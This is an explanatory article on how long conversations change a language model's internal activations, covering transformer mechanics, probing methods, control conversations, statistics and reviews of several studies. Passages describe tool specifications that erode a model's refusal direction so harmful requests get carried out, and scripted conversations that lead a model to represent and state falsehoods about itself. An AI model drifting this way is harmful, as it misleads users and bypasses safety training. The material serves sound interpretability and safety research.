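# Whether a long conversation changes a language model's internal state before it answers

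## How earlier conversation reaches a model's next answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To produce a reply, software picks one piece using those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The context is all the text the network receives at a given step. In a chat, it includes the earlier turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply.

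A user may ask a model the same question in an empty chat or at the end of a conversation that has run for hours. The network is the same in both cases, but the numbers it computes on the way to an answer differ. Those numbers are the model's internal state, or activations. Anyone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the network computes, can record the activations. It is easy to show that the two states differ but much harder to show that the difference matters, because of how earlier text enters a new computation.

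### One vector per token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat's list of messages becomes a single sequence of tokens, often with control tokens that mark the role of each message's sender. A question in the tenth turn therefore comes at the end of a sequence that also contains the earlier turns.

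The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The 8-billion-parameter model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

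Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a feed-forward network. With some normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at one position like this:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward network works on the vector after attention has added to it. Since every layer only adds, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

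Attention is the only part of the standard transformer that moves information between positions, so an earlier conversation can affect how the model processes a later question only through attention. The feed-forward network processes each position separately.

### What attention takes from earlier turns

An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position available to it, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies each value by its position's weight and adds up the results, and a fourth matrix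 maps the sum back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while the values determine what information moves.

Chat models use causal attention, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the vector at position t therefore depends only on tokens 1 to t. Manson (2025) illustrates this in *Curved Inference* by testing two small models on single-sentence prompts, rather than conversations, that differed in one late word, such as advice to practise a delivery "repeatedly" or "desperately". The vectors' paths through the layers hardly differed for tokens before the changed word, and separated from that word on.

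When a user asks a new question, the results the model computed for earlier turns don't change, so software stores the keys and values of all past tokens in a KV cache. Each token of the new question produces its own query and uses it to draw on the stored values. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this cache at 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and at more than 100 megabytes after 20 turns. They also showed that the cache contains no information beyond the residual vectors of the earlier tokens, since the keys and values can be computed exactly from those vectors. When they removed the cache from six models and recomputed everything at each step, the models produced the same tokens.

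A model's internal states depend on the token sequence, regardless of who wrote it. A replayed conversation, meaning a transcript written elsewhere and fed to a model as if the model had taken part in it, therefore gives the same internal states as a live conversation with the same tokens, apart from rounding. If an application deletes or edits an old turn, every later token has a different history, so the software must recompute the keys and values from the edit onwards.

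Some models limit how far back attention reaches. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers use a sliding window and attend only to recent tokens. Information from many turns back can reach the question directly in the other five layers, or indirectly through tokens in between that already carry some of it. Qasim and colleagues add that in sliding-window layers, a token's key also depends on its position within the window, but its value does not.

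Kulumba and colleagues note that the last token before the reply is the only position with access to the whole context, and that the model predicts the next token from that position's vector. They studied a model that switches from English to French after a particular three-word Latin phrase. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads move information about the phrase to the last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

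### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token and the model had a single attention head. A token of the question starts at (1, 0). Its own value is (0, 0). An earlier token, from a previous turn, has the value (0, 2). The head gives 30% of its attention to the earlier token and 70% to the question token itself. The attention output is

0.3 × (0, 2) + 0.7 × (0, 0) = (0, 0.6)

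and the question token moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6). In an empty chat the earlier token is missing. All the attention goes to the question token, its value contributes nothing, and the vector stays at (1, 0).

Both runs use the same question token and the same weights, so the whole difference, (0, 0.6), came from a stored value. In a real model, the feed-forward network would process (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), the next layer would form a different query, and the difference could grow, shrink or change direction in the remaining layers. Softmax also gives every token that attention can reach a share above zero, so even irrelevant filler text reduces the other tokens' shares and affects the result.

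### The weights stay the same

People sometimes describe a long conversation as if it retrained the model. In the literal sense it does not: the weights after a thousand turns are the weights from before the first. There is, however, a mathematical sense in which context resembles a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that, for a simplified transformer block, running the block with some context gives the same output as running it without that context and with slightly different feed-forward weights. They give the formula for the smallest such change. If W is the first feed-forward weight matrix, a the attention output without the context and d the difference that the context makes to it, the change is

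ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The worked example fits this if we treat the vector after the attention step as a and ignore normalisation and the residual path around the feed-forward network. Here a is (1, 0) and d is (0, 0.6). The altered matrix applied to (1, 0) gives exactly the same result as the original matrix applied to (1, 0.6).

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs of current open models, where the block also needs a change to a scaling vector. They tested this on two Gemma 3 models, using a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With the altered weights and no prompt, the models closely reproduced the output probabilities that the prompt had produced, though the method became numerically unstable at lower precision. The altered weights only describe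 the computation, and the running model's own weights stay the same. The equivalent change is different for every token, so the researchers had to recompute it at each step. A new chat doesn't include the earlier context, so the effect disappears.

### Different prompts give different states

The model's design thus produces some internal difference between a long conversation and an empty chat. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers of the kind described above, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum context length and real-analytic components (a strict form of smoothness in which a power series describes the function around every point). If the developer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution and trains for any finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0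 and 1, then with probability one the mapping from prompts to final-layer vectors at the last token position is injective, meaning that any two different prompts within the maximum length produce different vectors.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights has no chance of landing on. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. They then show that a gradient step cannot move a continuous distribution of weights onto the measure-zero set where the vectors are equal, so the vectors almost surely still differ after training.

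The result applies to token sequences. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that individual components of a transformer map different vectors to the same output. Different inputs give different outputs only when the inputs are real text. A developer could also force a collision, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector. The proof also leaves out the rounding that happens on real computers.

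Tests on existing models suggest that rounding seldom gives different prompts the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code and compared the last-token vectors in about 5 billion pairs on six models. They found no collisions, which they defined as two vectors less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

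The two works seem to disagree about the effect of length. In GPT-2, Nikolaou and colleagues saw the distances between prompts rise over short lengths and then level off, while von Strauss reports that the worst cases become less separated as contexts get longer. But von Strauss divides the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. Longer prompts can differ in more tokens, which by itself would lower the ratio. Neither result suggests that a long conversation and an empty chat would end in the same state.

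Asking the same question in both settings gives the model two different prompts, so the theorem guarantees, for practically any model it covers, that the states before the answer differ. This holds whatever the earlier conversation was about, and even if the prompts differ only by a comma. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the next-token distribution, with the same caveat about rounding. A difference in states or in output probabilities therefore doesn't prove much by itself. The open questions are how large the change is, in which direction it goes, which feature of the conversation causes it, and how it affects the answer.

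### Terms for describing the difference

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property, such as factuality, appears to vary. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along that line, and is computed as a dot product with a vector of length 1. In the worked example, the projection onto (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.6, while the projection onto (1, 0) is 1 in both contexts. If (1, 0) tracked whether a statement is true and (0, 1) tracked how formal the text is, the conversation would have changed the model's representation of formality but not of truth. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a concept has a more complicated shape.

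A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Injectivity makes this distinction more important, because the final state almost surely identifies the entire prompt, including any parts the model doesn't use. Probes can also miss information that the model uses. In the Latin-phrase model, probes for French and English classified the state as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though disrupting the last position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French.

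The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its effect on the answer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses a standard measure, the Fisher information, to find the directions in which a small change to the last-token vector most affects the predicted probabilities. A large shift along an insensitive direction may have less effect than a small shift along a sensitive one. In the two-dimensional case, the shift of 0.6 would have no effect on the answer if no later weight acted on the second number. To establish an effect, researchers have to intervene, for instance by copying activations from one run into another (activation patching).

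An output classifier is a separate safety model that judges the text another model writes, without access to that model's residual stream. Preference training raises the probability of replies that people, or a reward model (a network that scores replies), rate higher. It changes the weights before the conversation starts, and the same weights then process both an empty chat and a conversation of a hundred turns.

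## Stating the claim and choosing the control conversations

The claim that a long conversation changes a model before it answers can mean at least five different things. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others, so it helps to say in advance what result would refute each.

### Five claims and what would refute them

The weakest claim is that the internal states differ. It would be false only if two different prompts produced the same last-token vector, which the injectivity theorem practically rules out.

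A more informative claim is that the states differ along a direction with a known meaning, such as factuality. This claim fails if the projection onto that direction changes no more than projections onto random directions do, or if the direction stops tracking the property in long conversations. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found a case of the second failure in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained probes on single questions to detect whether a question was unanswerable from the information given. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98 on held-out questions from the same datasets. When they were applied to conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece, their AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle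 and late layers of three of the four models. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, so the information was present, but along a direction 57 to 81 degrees away from the single-question ones.

Another claim is that the conversation's content, or the role it gives the model, causes the shift, rather than length alone. This claim is false if unrelated text of the same length moves the state equally far in the same direction.

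Another possible claim is that the shift causes the answer. Researchers can test this by replacing the model's state at one layer and position during a long conversation with the corresponding state from an empty chat. If the answer doesn't change, the shift at that layer and position was not needed to produce it, although other layers or positions may still have carried the effect.

The last claim is that the shift is invisible in the text. Since the text and the weights determine the state, "invisible" can only mean that a particular reader, such as a person or an output classifier, fails to detect the shift. A text-only classifier that predicts the shift as well as a probe does would refute the claim. In the conversations that Kamiński and colleagues built, a state's relative position in its conversation was enough to score 0.934. When they compared only states from the same turn number,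 the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and a simple classifier that weighted the words in the user's messages scored 0.79, so the probes had no clear advantage over the words alone.

### General limits of probing

Most of the evidence on these claims comes from probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong with them. A probe's score means little without a comparison, because probes can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for linear probes but not for non-linear ones.

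A model's representations can contain a property that the model does not use. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed a property from the representations and the model's performance did not necessarily fall much, even when probes had detected the property well. Researchers also have to choose in advance which properties to probe for. If they train only a probe for factuality, they will miss a conversation's effect on, say, deference to the user.

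### What each control conversation rules out

Many factors differ between a long conversation and an empty chat. Each context in this table keeps some of them fixed.

| Context before the question | What it shares with the conversation under test | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Empty chat | Only the question | The total shift, with no cause identified |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Number of tokens and turns | Whether length alone produces the shift |
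| Same text, sentences shuffled | Words, topic and length | Whether topic and vocabulary are enough |
| Same content framed as fiction | Events and statements | Whether exposure to the content is enough |
| Replayed conversation against a self-held one | User's side and topic | Whether it matters that the model wrote the replies |
| Same last message after a different history | Latest message | Whether the latest message alone sets the state |

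An empty chat is a fair baseline only if the question makes sense by itself. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of 180 real conversations with the full conversation, alone, or with a summary of the earlier turns. A judge model rated the answers with and without the conversation as different in a way that could change what the user does in 44.7% of cases, after weighting. With the summary, the figure was 30.8%. Much of the difference may reflect missing information, because a last message such as "Which one would you choose?" can't be answered without the earlier turns. Tannenbaum also drew only one random answer per condition, and two answers to the same full conversation would sometimes differ too. Studies of internal states can avoid the problem of missing information by using self-contained questions.

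Conversation length is easy to overlook because so many measurements grow with it. *PsychoPass* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.991 for classifiers trained on 7,525 adversarial conversations. The classifiers used features of the path each conversation traced through an embedding space. Removing the number of turns from these features did not change the score, because the length of the path grows with every turn and supplied the same information.

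Shuffling the sentences keeps the vocabulary but destroys the argument. The researcher should shuffle within each message, so that the speakers and the number of turns stay the same, and leave the final question intact. If the shift remains after shuffling, it probably comes from the topic, but its disappearance is harder to interpret because the strangeness of shuffled text also affects the model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models internally track how unexpected the latest token was, and that this signal affects how certain their next predictions are.

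The same work shows why replayed conversations need to be compared with self-held ones. A model rarely writes the same replies as another author, so the two versions usually contain different tokens. Llama 3.1 70B made more certain predictions when it processed its own replies to 20 prompts than when it processed four other models' replies to them. This difference was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In another test, G. and Lindsey kept the chat format but replaced the assistant's turns with a different model's. The vectors that tracked the model's uncertainty in the two versions were nearly perpendicular. For factuality, though, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shifts in replayed and self-held conversations, and much weaker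 shifts after explicit fiction.

To build a self-held version of a recorded conversation, researchers can follow *Tokengeist* (2026), which keeps the user's messages and tool results and has the model under test regenerate every assistant turn in order. The user's later messages may then fit the new replies badly, because the user was responding to the original ones.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the remaining control, which keeps the last message the same but changes the history before it. They took conversations in which a user revealed a task over several turns, kept all the user's messages, and replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score of the final answer rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average was small, but there were large effects in both directions.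 Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Li and colleagues checked two other explanations. Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the context, so in 264 conversations they repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the original reply's word count. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, although the token counts still differed substantially. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Only 43 of 60 selected edits had the same kind of effect in all three runs. So for 40 conversations with one model, Li and colleagues regenerated the final answer from the unedited history. The short edit scored 0.358 higher than this baseline, but they had chosen these conversations because the model did badly in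 them.

### Where to read the state

The last token before the reply is the only common place to read the model's internal state before it produces any output, so the vector there cannot contain anything from the reply. In most chat formats, this token is part of the marker that opens the model's turn, so it is the same in every context. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a reading taken just before the final answer reflects that reasoning too.

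At the first answer token, the model's input already includes part of its own output. If it says "Yes" after a conversation and "No" in an empty chat, the two states differ partly because the tokens differ. Lampinen and colleagues dealt with this by supplying both answers to each question in every context and reading the state at the "Yes" or "No". They could then compare how the model represented a true and a false answer, including answers it would not have chosen. But they note that when the state is read after the answer, there is no straightforward way to check whether that state caused the answer.

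Averaging over the whole reply gives a less noisy measurement, but the average also reflects the words in the reply. A refusal and a compliant reply contain different words, and a probe can separate them by those words alone. The average may be useful for monitoring a model, but it can't show that the model's internal state changed before it began to answer.

### Why raw distance misleads

Many studies summarise the change in internal state as a Euclidean distance or as a cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Both distances depend on factors that may be unrelated to the answer.

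Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each vector into four parts: an overall mean, an average for its position in the sequence, an average for the text it belongs to, and a remainder. On the same web text, the positional part was 84% as large as the full set of vectors (after subtracting the mean) in GPT-2, and 14% as large in Llama 2. A question's vectors may therefore differ between position 20 and position 5,000 because of position alone, by an amount that depends on the model. The text averages clustered by topic. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters, so a change of subject also increases the distance between vectors. Vector size grows more than a hundredfold through GPT-2's layers, which makes Euclidean distances from different layers hard to compare.

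A few entries in the vector can dominate either measure. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls these entries rogue dimensions and finds that one to five of them often determine most of the similarity between two vectors. Rogue dimensions correlate with absolute position and punctuation, and they don't dominate the model's behaviour to the same degree. Suppose a state has three entries and the first is a rogue dimension. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) differ completely in the other two entries, yet their cosine distance is only 0.0001 and their Euclidean distance is 1.4. The Euclidean distance between (100, 1, 0) and (60, 1, 0) is 40, although they differ only in the first entry.

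Pooling different tasks can reverse a result. Li and colleagues measured how far their edits moved the state at later user messages, and compared edits that improved the final answer with edits that made no difference. The helpful edits seemed to move the state less when all tasks were pooled, but they moved it more when edits were compared within the same conversation. The result reversed because the two groups of edits contained different mixes of tasks.

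### How many texts an experiment needs

Suppose a researcher takes 20 conversations and asks the same 100 questions after each, which gives 2,000 readings. Readings from the same conversation resemble each other, because whatever is peculiar to that text affects all 100. If m is the number of questions per text and ρ is the correlation between two readings from the same text, the design effect is

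1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 2,000 readings are therefore equivalent to about 2,000 / 20.8, or 96, independent ones, and the true standard error is about 4.6 times what you would get by treating all 2,000 as independent.

Adding texts helps much more than adding questions per text. With 20 texts, ten questions each would give 200 readings worth about 71 independent ones, and no number of questions could raise that total above 100. With 100 texts, 20 questions each would give 2,000 readings worth about 417 independent ones. Lampinen and colleagues used large sets of questions but acknowledge that they tested relatively few conversations, which is a weakness of their study.

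The formula assumes that any two readings from the same text are equally correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a statistical model with one random offset per group makes the same assumption and can misestimate the error if some groups are more uniform than others. If the researcher asks each question in both contexts, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the differences, which may be lower than the correlation between the raw readings. Asking the same 100 questions after every text also makes readings from different texts correlated, and the formula does not account for this.

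*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions, and reports that on real evaluations they were up to three times as large as the naive ones. With only 20 texts, this correction may be unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that confidence intervals based on such standard errors can fail in small samples, and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups. A simpler and more cautious option is to average the readings within each group and treat the averages as the sample, which would give a sample size of 20 in the example above. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who disclose mental health symptoms, does this with 42 groups of prompts.

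### Two studies judged against these controls

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether added context changes a model's internal state and leads to hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, and generated two series of snippets for each question. One series was relevant but contained subtle errors, and the other was irrelevant or misleading. They added the snippets to the context over 15 rounds, testing six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After each round, they measured the cosine distance between the model's state and its state without the added context, typically at the last token of the last layer.

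They report that this drift grows and then levels off after five to seven rounds, but their numbers vary by model. With relevant text, the drift in Llama3-8B rose from 0.193 to 0.239 by the third round and then fell to 0.212. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 0.155 to 0.115. After one round in Llama3-8B, relevant and irrelevant text moved the state almost equally far (0.1925 and 0.1938), as one would expect if the presence of extra text mattered more than its content.

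Wei and colleagues also argue that attention "locks" onto false content, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much attention has changed, settles near 0.69. The maximum possible divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693, and every model was already above 0.67 after one round. Wei and colleagues compared attention over a short prompt with attention over a much longer one and filled the missing positions with values near zero. This pushes the divergence towards its maximum as the prompt grows, almost regardless of the text's content.

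The behavioural data have problems too. In every reported round from the seventh on, all six models' answers have the same similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 for relevant text and 0.8119 for irrelevant text. Six models writing their own answers would be very unlikely to agree to four decimal places. In rounds 7 and 15, all the behavioural figures for Llama3-8B are identical to those for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

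Wei and colleagues included an empty baseline and a form of unrelated text, but did not match the two series for length. They had no shuffled, fictional or self-held version, and they did not intervene on the states. Their results support the claim that the states differ, but don't justify describing the findings as causal evidence.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a much better controlled design to study why models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents with access to tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat format and 3% of the same requests in agent format. Pan and colleagues made a harmless version of each of 400 harmful requests, changing as little as possible. They used 70% of the pairs to compute a refusal direction, which is the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless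 ones. For the remaining pairs, they projected the state at the last token of the prompt onto this direction to get a refusal score. They then added the parts of an agent's context one at a time. The table shows how well the score separated harmful from harmless requests, measured by AUROC.

| Context | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
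| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat padded to about the full length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Full context, specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full context, specifications with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications, which describe each tool in a structured format called JSON, had the largest effect. Their length explains little of this effect in Llama and Mistral, and roughly a third of it in Qwen. Rewriting the specifications as plain text with the same meaning restored much of the separation, but keeping the format and replacing the words with meaningless ones restored little. The format therefore seems to matter more than the content. Pan and colleagues report an average loss of 0.136 from the specifications,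 but they measured it from the plain chat, so it includes the loss from the parts added earlier. Adding the specifications accounts for about 0.10 of it on average.

Pan and colleagues also tested causation in Llama by subtracting the average shift that the JSON format produces for harmful requests. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice the strength, 77.5% of outputs were malformed. They did not report steering with a random vector of the same size, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general, although only 7.5% of outputs were malformed at the lower strength.

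This study addresses four of the five claims. It finds a difference, shows that the difference lies along a meaningful direction, separates it from length, and intervenes on it. It doesn't test a shuffled, fictional or replayed version of the context. The context is a set of instructions and tool descriptions placed around a single request, so the study can't show that earlier turns have the same effect. AUROC also depends only on how the scores rank, so it would stay the same if a long conversation lowered the refusal score of every request by the same amount, even if the model then refused far fewer harmful requests.

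## Measuring what the model represents as true before and after a conversation

Factuality is convenient to measure because the answer to a question such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" doesn't depend on the preceding conversation. If a model's internal state separates true answers from false ones in an empty chat, and the separation reverses after a conversation, the reversal can be interpreted as a change in what the model represents as true. A raw distance between vectors shows only how much the state changed.

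Earlier evidence from very short contexts suggested that this could happen. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained truth probes on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and applied them to statements with and without a premise in front. Premises that supported or contradicted a statement moved the probe's output, as they should, but unrelated premises and random characters often moved it too. When they shifted the model's representation of a premise along the truth direction, the representation of the statement after it also moved along that direction, so the direction seems to play some part in how these models draw inferences from context.

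Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the question in conversations of several turns. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model.

### How to build the truth probe

The researchers first asked a language model to write yes/no questions on a topic and then to rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "No" are correct about equally often in the resulting sets, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "Yes". Some sets were generic, with questions about basic science or the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Others covered the subject of one conversation, with questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

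Next, the researchers put each question into the context twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token after every layer. They labelled each recording factual or non-factual. A regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights to limit memorisation, learned to predict the label from 90% of the generic questions, and the other 10% served as a test set. The regression gives an activation x the score

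φ = w · x + b

where the vector w is the factuality direction and b is a constant. A positive score means that the probe classifies the answer as factual.

A short scripted conversation reversed the scores of a probe trained only in empty chats. In the script, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's replies follow this instruction, stating, for example, that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After the instruction alone, the probe separated true from false answers to held-out science questions less clearly. After two more turns with example answers, it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The scores of a probe for ethical answers, built in the same way, also reversed.

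Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model would be expected to give, which in an empty chat is usually the true one. To separate the two, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and kept the factual labels. As a simplified example, suppose each activation contains a number t, which is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and a number e, which is +1 for the expected answer and −1 for the unexpected one. In an empty chat, e = t, so the regression can use either. On opposite day, e = −t. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, e no longer predicts the label on average, so the regression has to rely on t.

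Finally, the researchers chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions in an empty chat, after opposite day, and after the conversations they wanted to test. This makes a later reversal on other questions more convincing, because the probe still works on generic questions in the long context. However, the probe's good results on generic questions after a conversation are partly due to choosing the layer this way.

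### The margin score

To summarise a set of questions in one number, Lampinen and colleagues subtract the score of the false answer from the score of the true answer and add up the differences:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The margin for a question q is the probe's score for the true answer a⁺ minus its score for the false answer a⁻. Suppose that in an empty chat the true answer scores +2.0 and the false answer −1.5, so the margin is 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5. After a conversation, the true answer scores −0.8 and the false one +1.2, so the margin is −0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0. The negative margin means the probe now scores the false answer as more factual than the true one.

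The margin doesn't change when a conversation shifts both answers' scores equally. If a conversation lowered the original scores by 3, to −1.0 and −4.5, the margin would still be 3.5, although the probe would now classify both answers as non-factual. One of the test conversations pushed all the answers somewhat towards the non-factual side and also reversed their order. Adding up the margins can also hide differences between questions. Nine questions with margins of +1 and one with a margin of −12 add up to −3, even though nine of the ten kept their order. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the share of questions that reverse as well as the total, and divide the total by the number of questions before comparing sets of different sizes.

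### Two conversations that reversed the order

The first test conversation is part of an exchange about machine consciousness that Shanahan and Singler published in 2024. A language model wrote the second on request. In it, an AI begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma produced neither conversation, but the researchers changed the names in the text to "Gemma" and replayed both to the model as its own history.

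After both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The model's answers changed in the same way. This table gives the share of questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty chat | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
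|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Because these sets are balanced, a model that had only become confused about chakras would still get about half the questions right by guessing. A score of 0% means it chose the wrong answer every time, which fits the reversed margin. The consciousness result is weaker evidence, partly because people dispute some of the answers counted as correct. Lampinen and colleagues included the more extreme conversation as a less ambiguous case.

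The effect also spread a little beyond the conversation's subject. Accuracy on identity questions fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakra conversation, in which the AI claims to be a god, but hardly changed after the other conversation. Accuracy on general science questions stayed nearly the same after both, so neither conversation made the model worse at answering questions in general.

Because the answers reversed along with the margins, anyone who asked the model these questions would have noticed the change. The experiment supports the claim that a state can shift along a meaningful direction, but it does not show a shift hidden from readers of the text.

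In the consciousness conversation, factuality became readable at around layers 24 to 26, and the reversal appeared there and in the later layers, so the result does not depend on picking one particular layer. Probes trained without the opposite-day examples gave similar results, so including those examples made less difference in these conversations than the opposite-day test would suggest.

### Varying the conversation

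Because replaying a text that someone else wrote might be an artificial case, the researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies made it necessary. The margin for consciousness questions reversed in much the same way. This is one conversation on one topic, but it suggests that the effect does not depend on replaying someone else's text.

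In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one saying they are and the other saying they aren't. The margin swung back and forth as the model took each part in turn. Length alone can't explain this, because the context only gets longer while the margin repeatedly changes direction.

The researchers also tried to undo the chakra shift by adding a single turn, in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a report of anything problematic, and the scripted reply criticises the earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the true answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions also shrank, while accuracy on them remained at 94.8%. The internal state could change without a matching change in behaviour because a margin can shrink a good deal before the order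 of the answers changes.

Fiction had a much weaker effect in tests where the user asks for a story and the model's reply contains one. The margins barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that has the tested model's name and becomes conscious, but still much less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a model adapts more when the context shows it playing a part than when the pretence is explicit. The weaker effect is unlikely to be due to too little text, because the user asked for ten pages for the story about the sun.

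The comparison still does not isolate the effect of framing, because the stories describe different events from the conversations and are told in one reply rather than over several turns. A closer match would present the chakra conversation's claims as dialogue in a novel, with the same number of turns and the same questions afterwards.

### Other models and an unsupervised probe

In the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model showed a somewhat weaker version of the same reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. Larger models may be more affected because they use context better, which would also fit the finding that they are more susceptible to attacks that fill the context with examples of bad behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether the small model's result was due to its size itself or to its weaker ability to process long text.

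They also tested Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. The opposite-day script reversed its factuality and ethics directions as well, though with more noise. They could not repeat the main experiment because the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty chat, so there was no reliable separation for a conversation to reverse. The evidence for a reversal after an ordinary conversation therefore comes from one model family.

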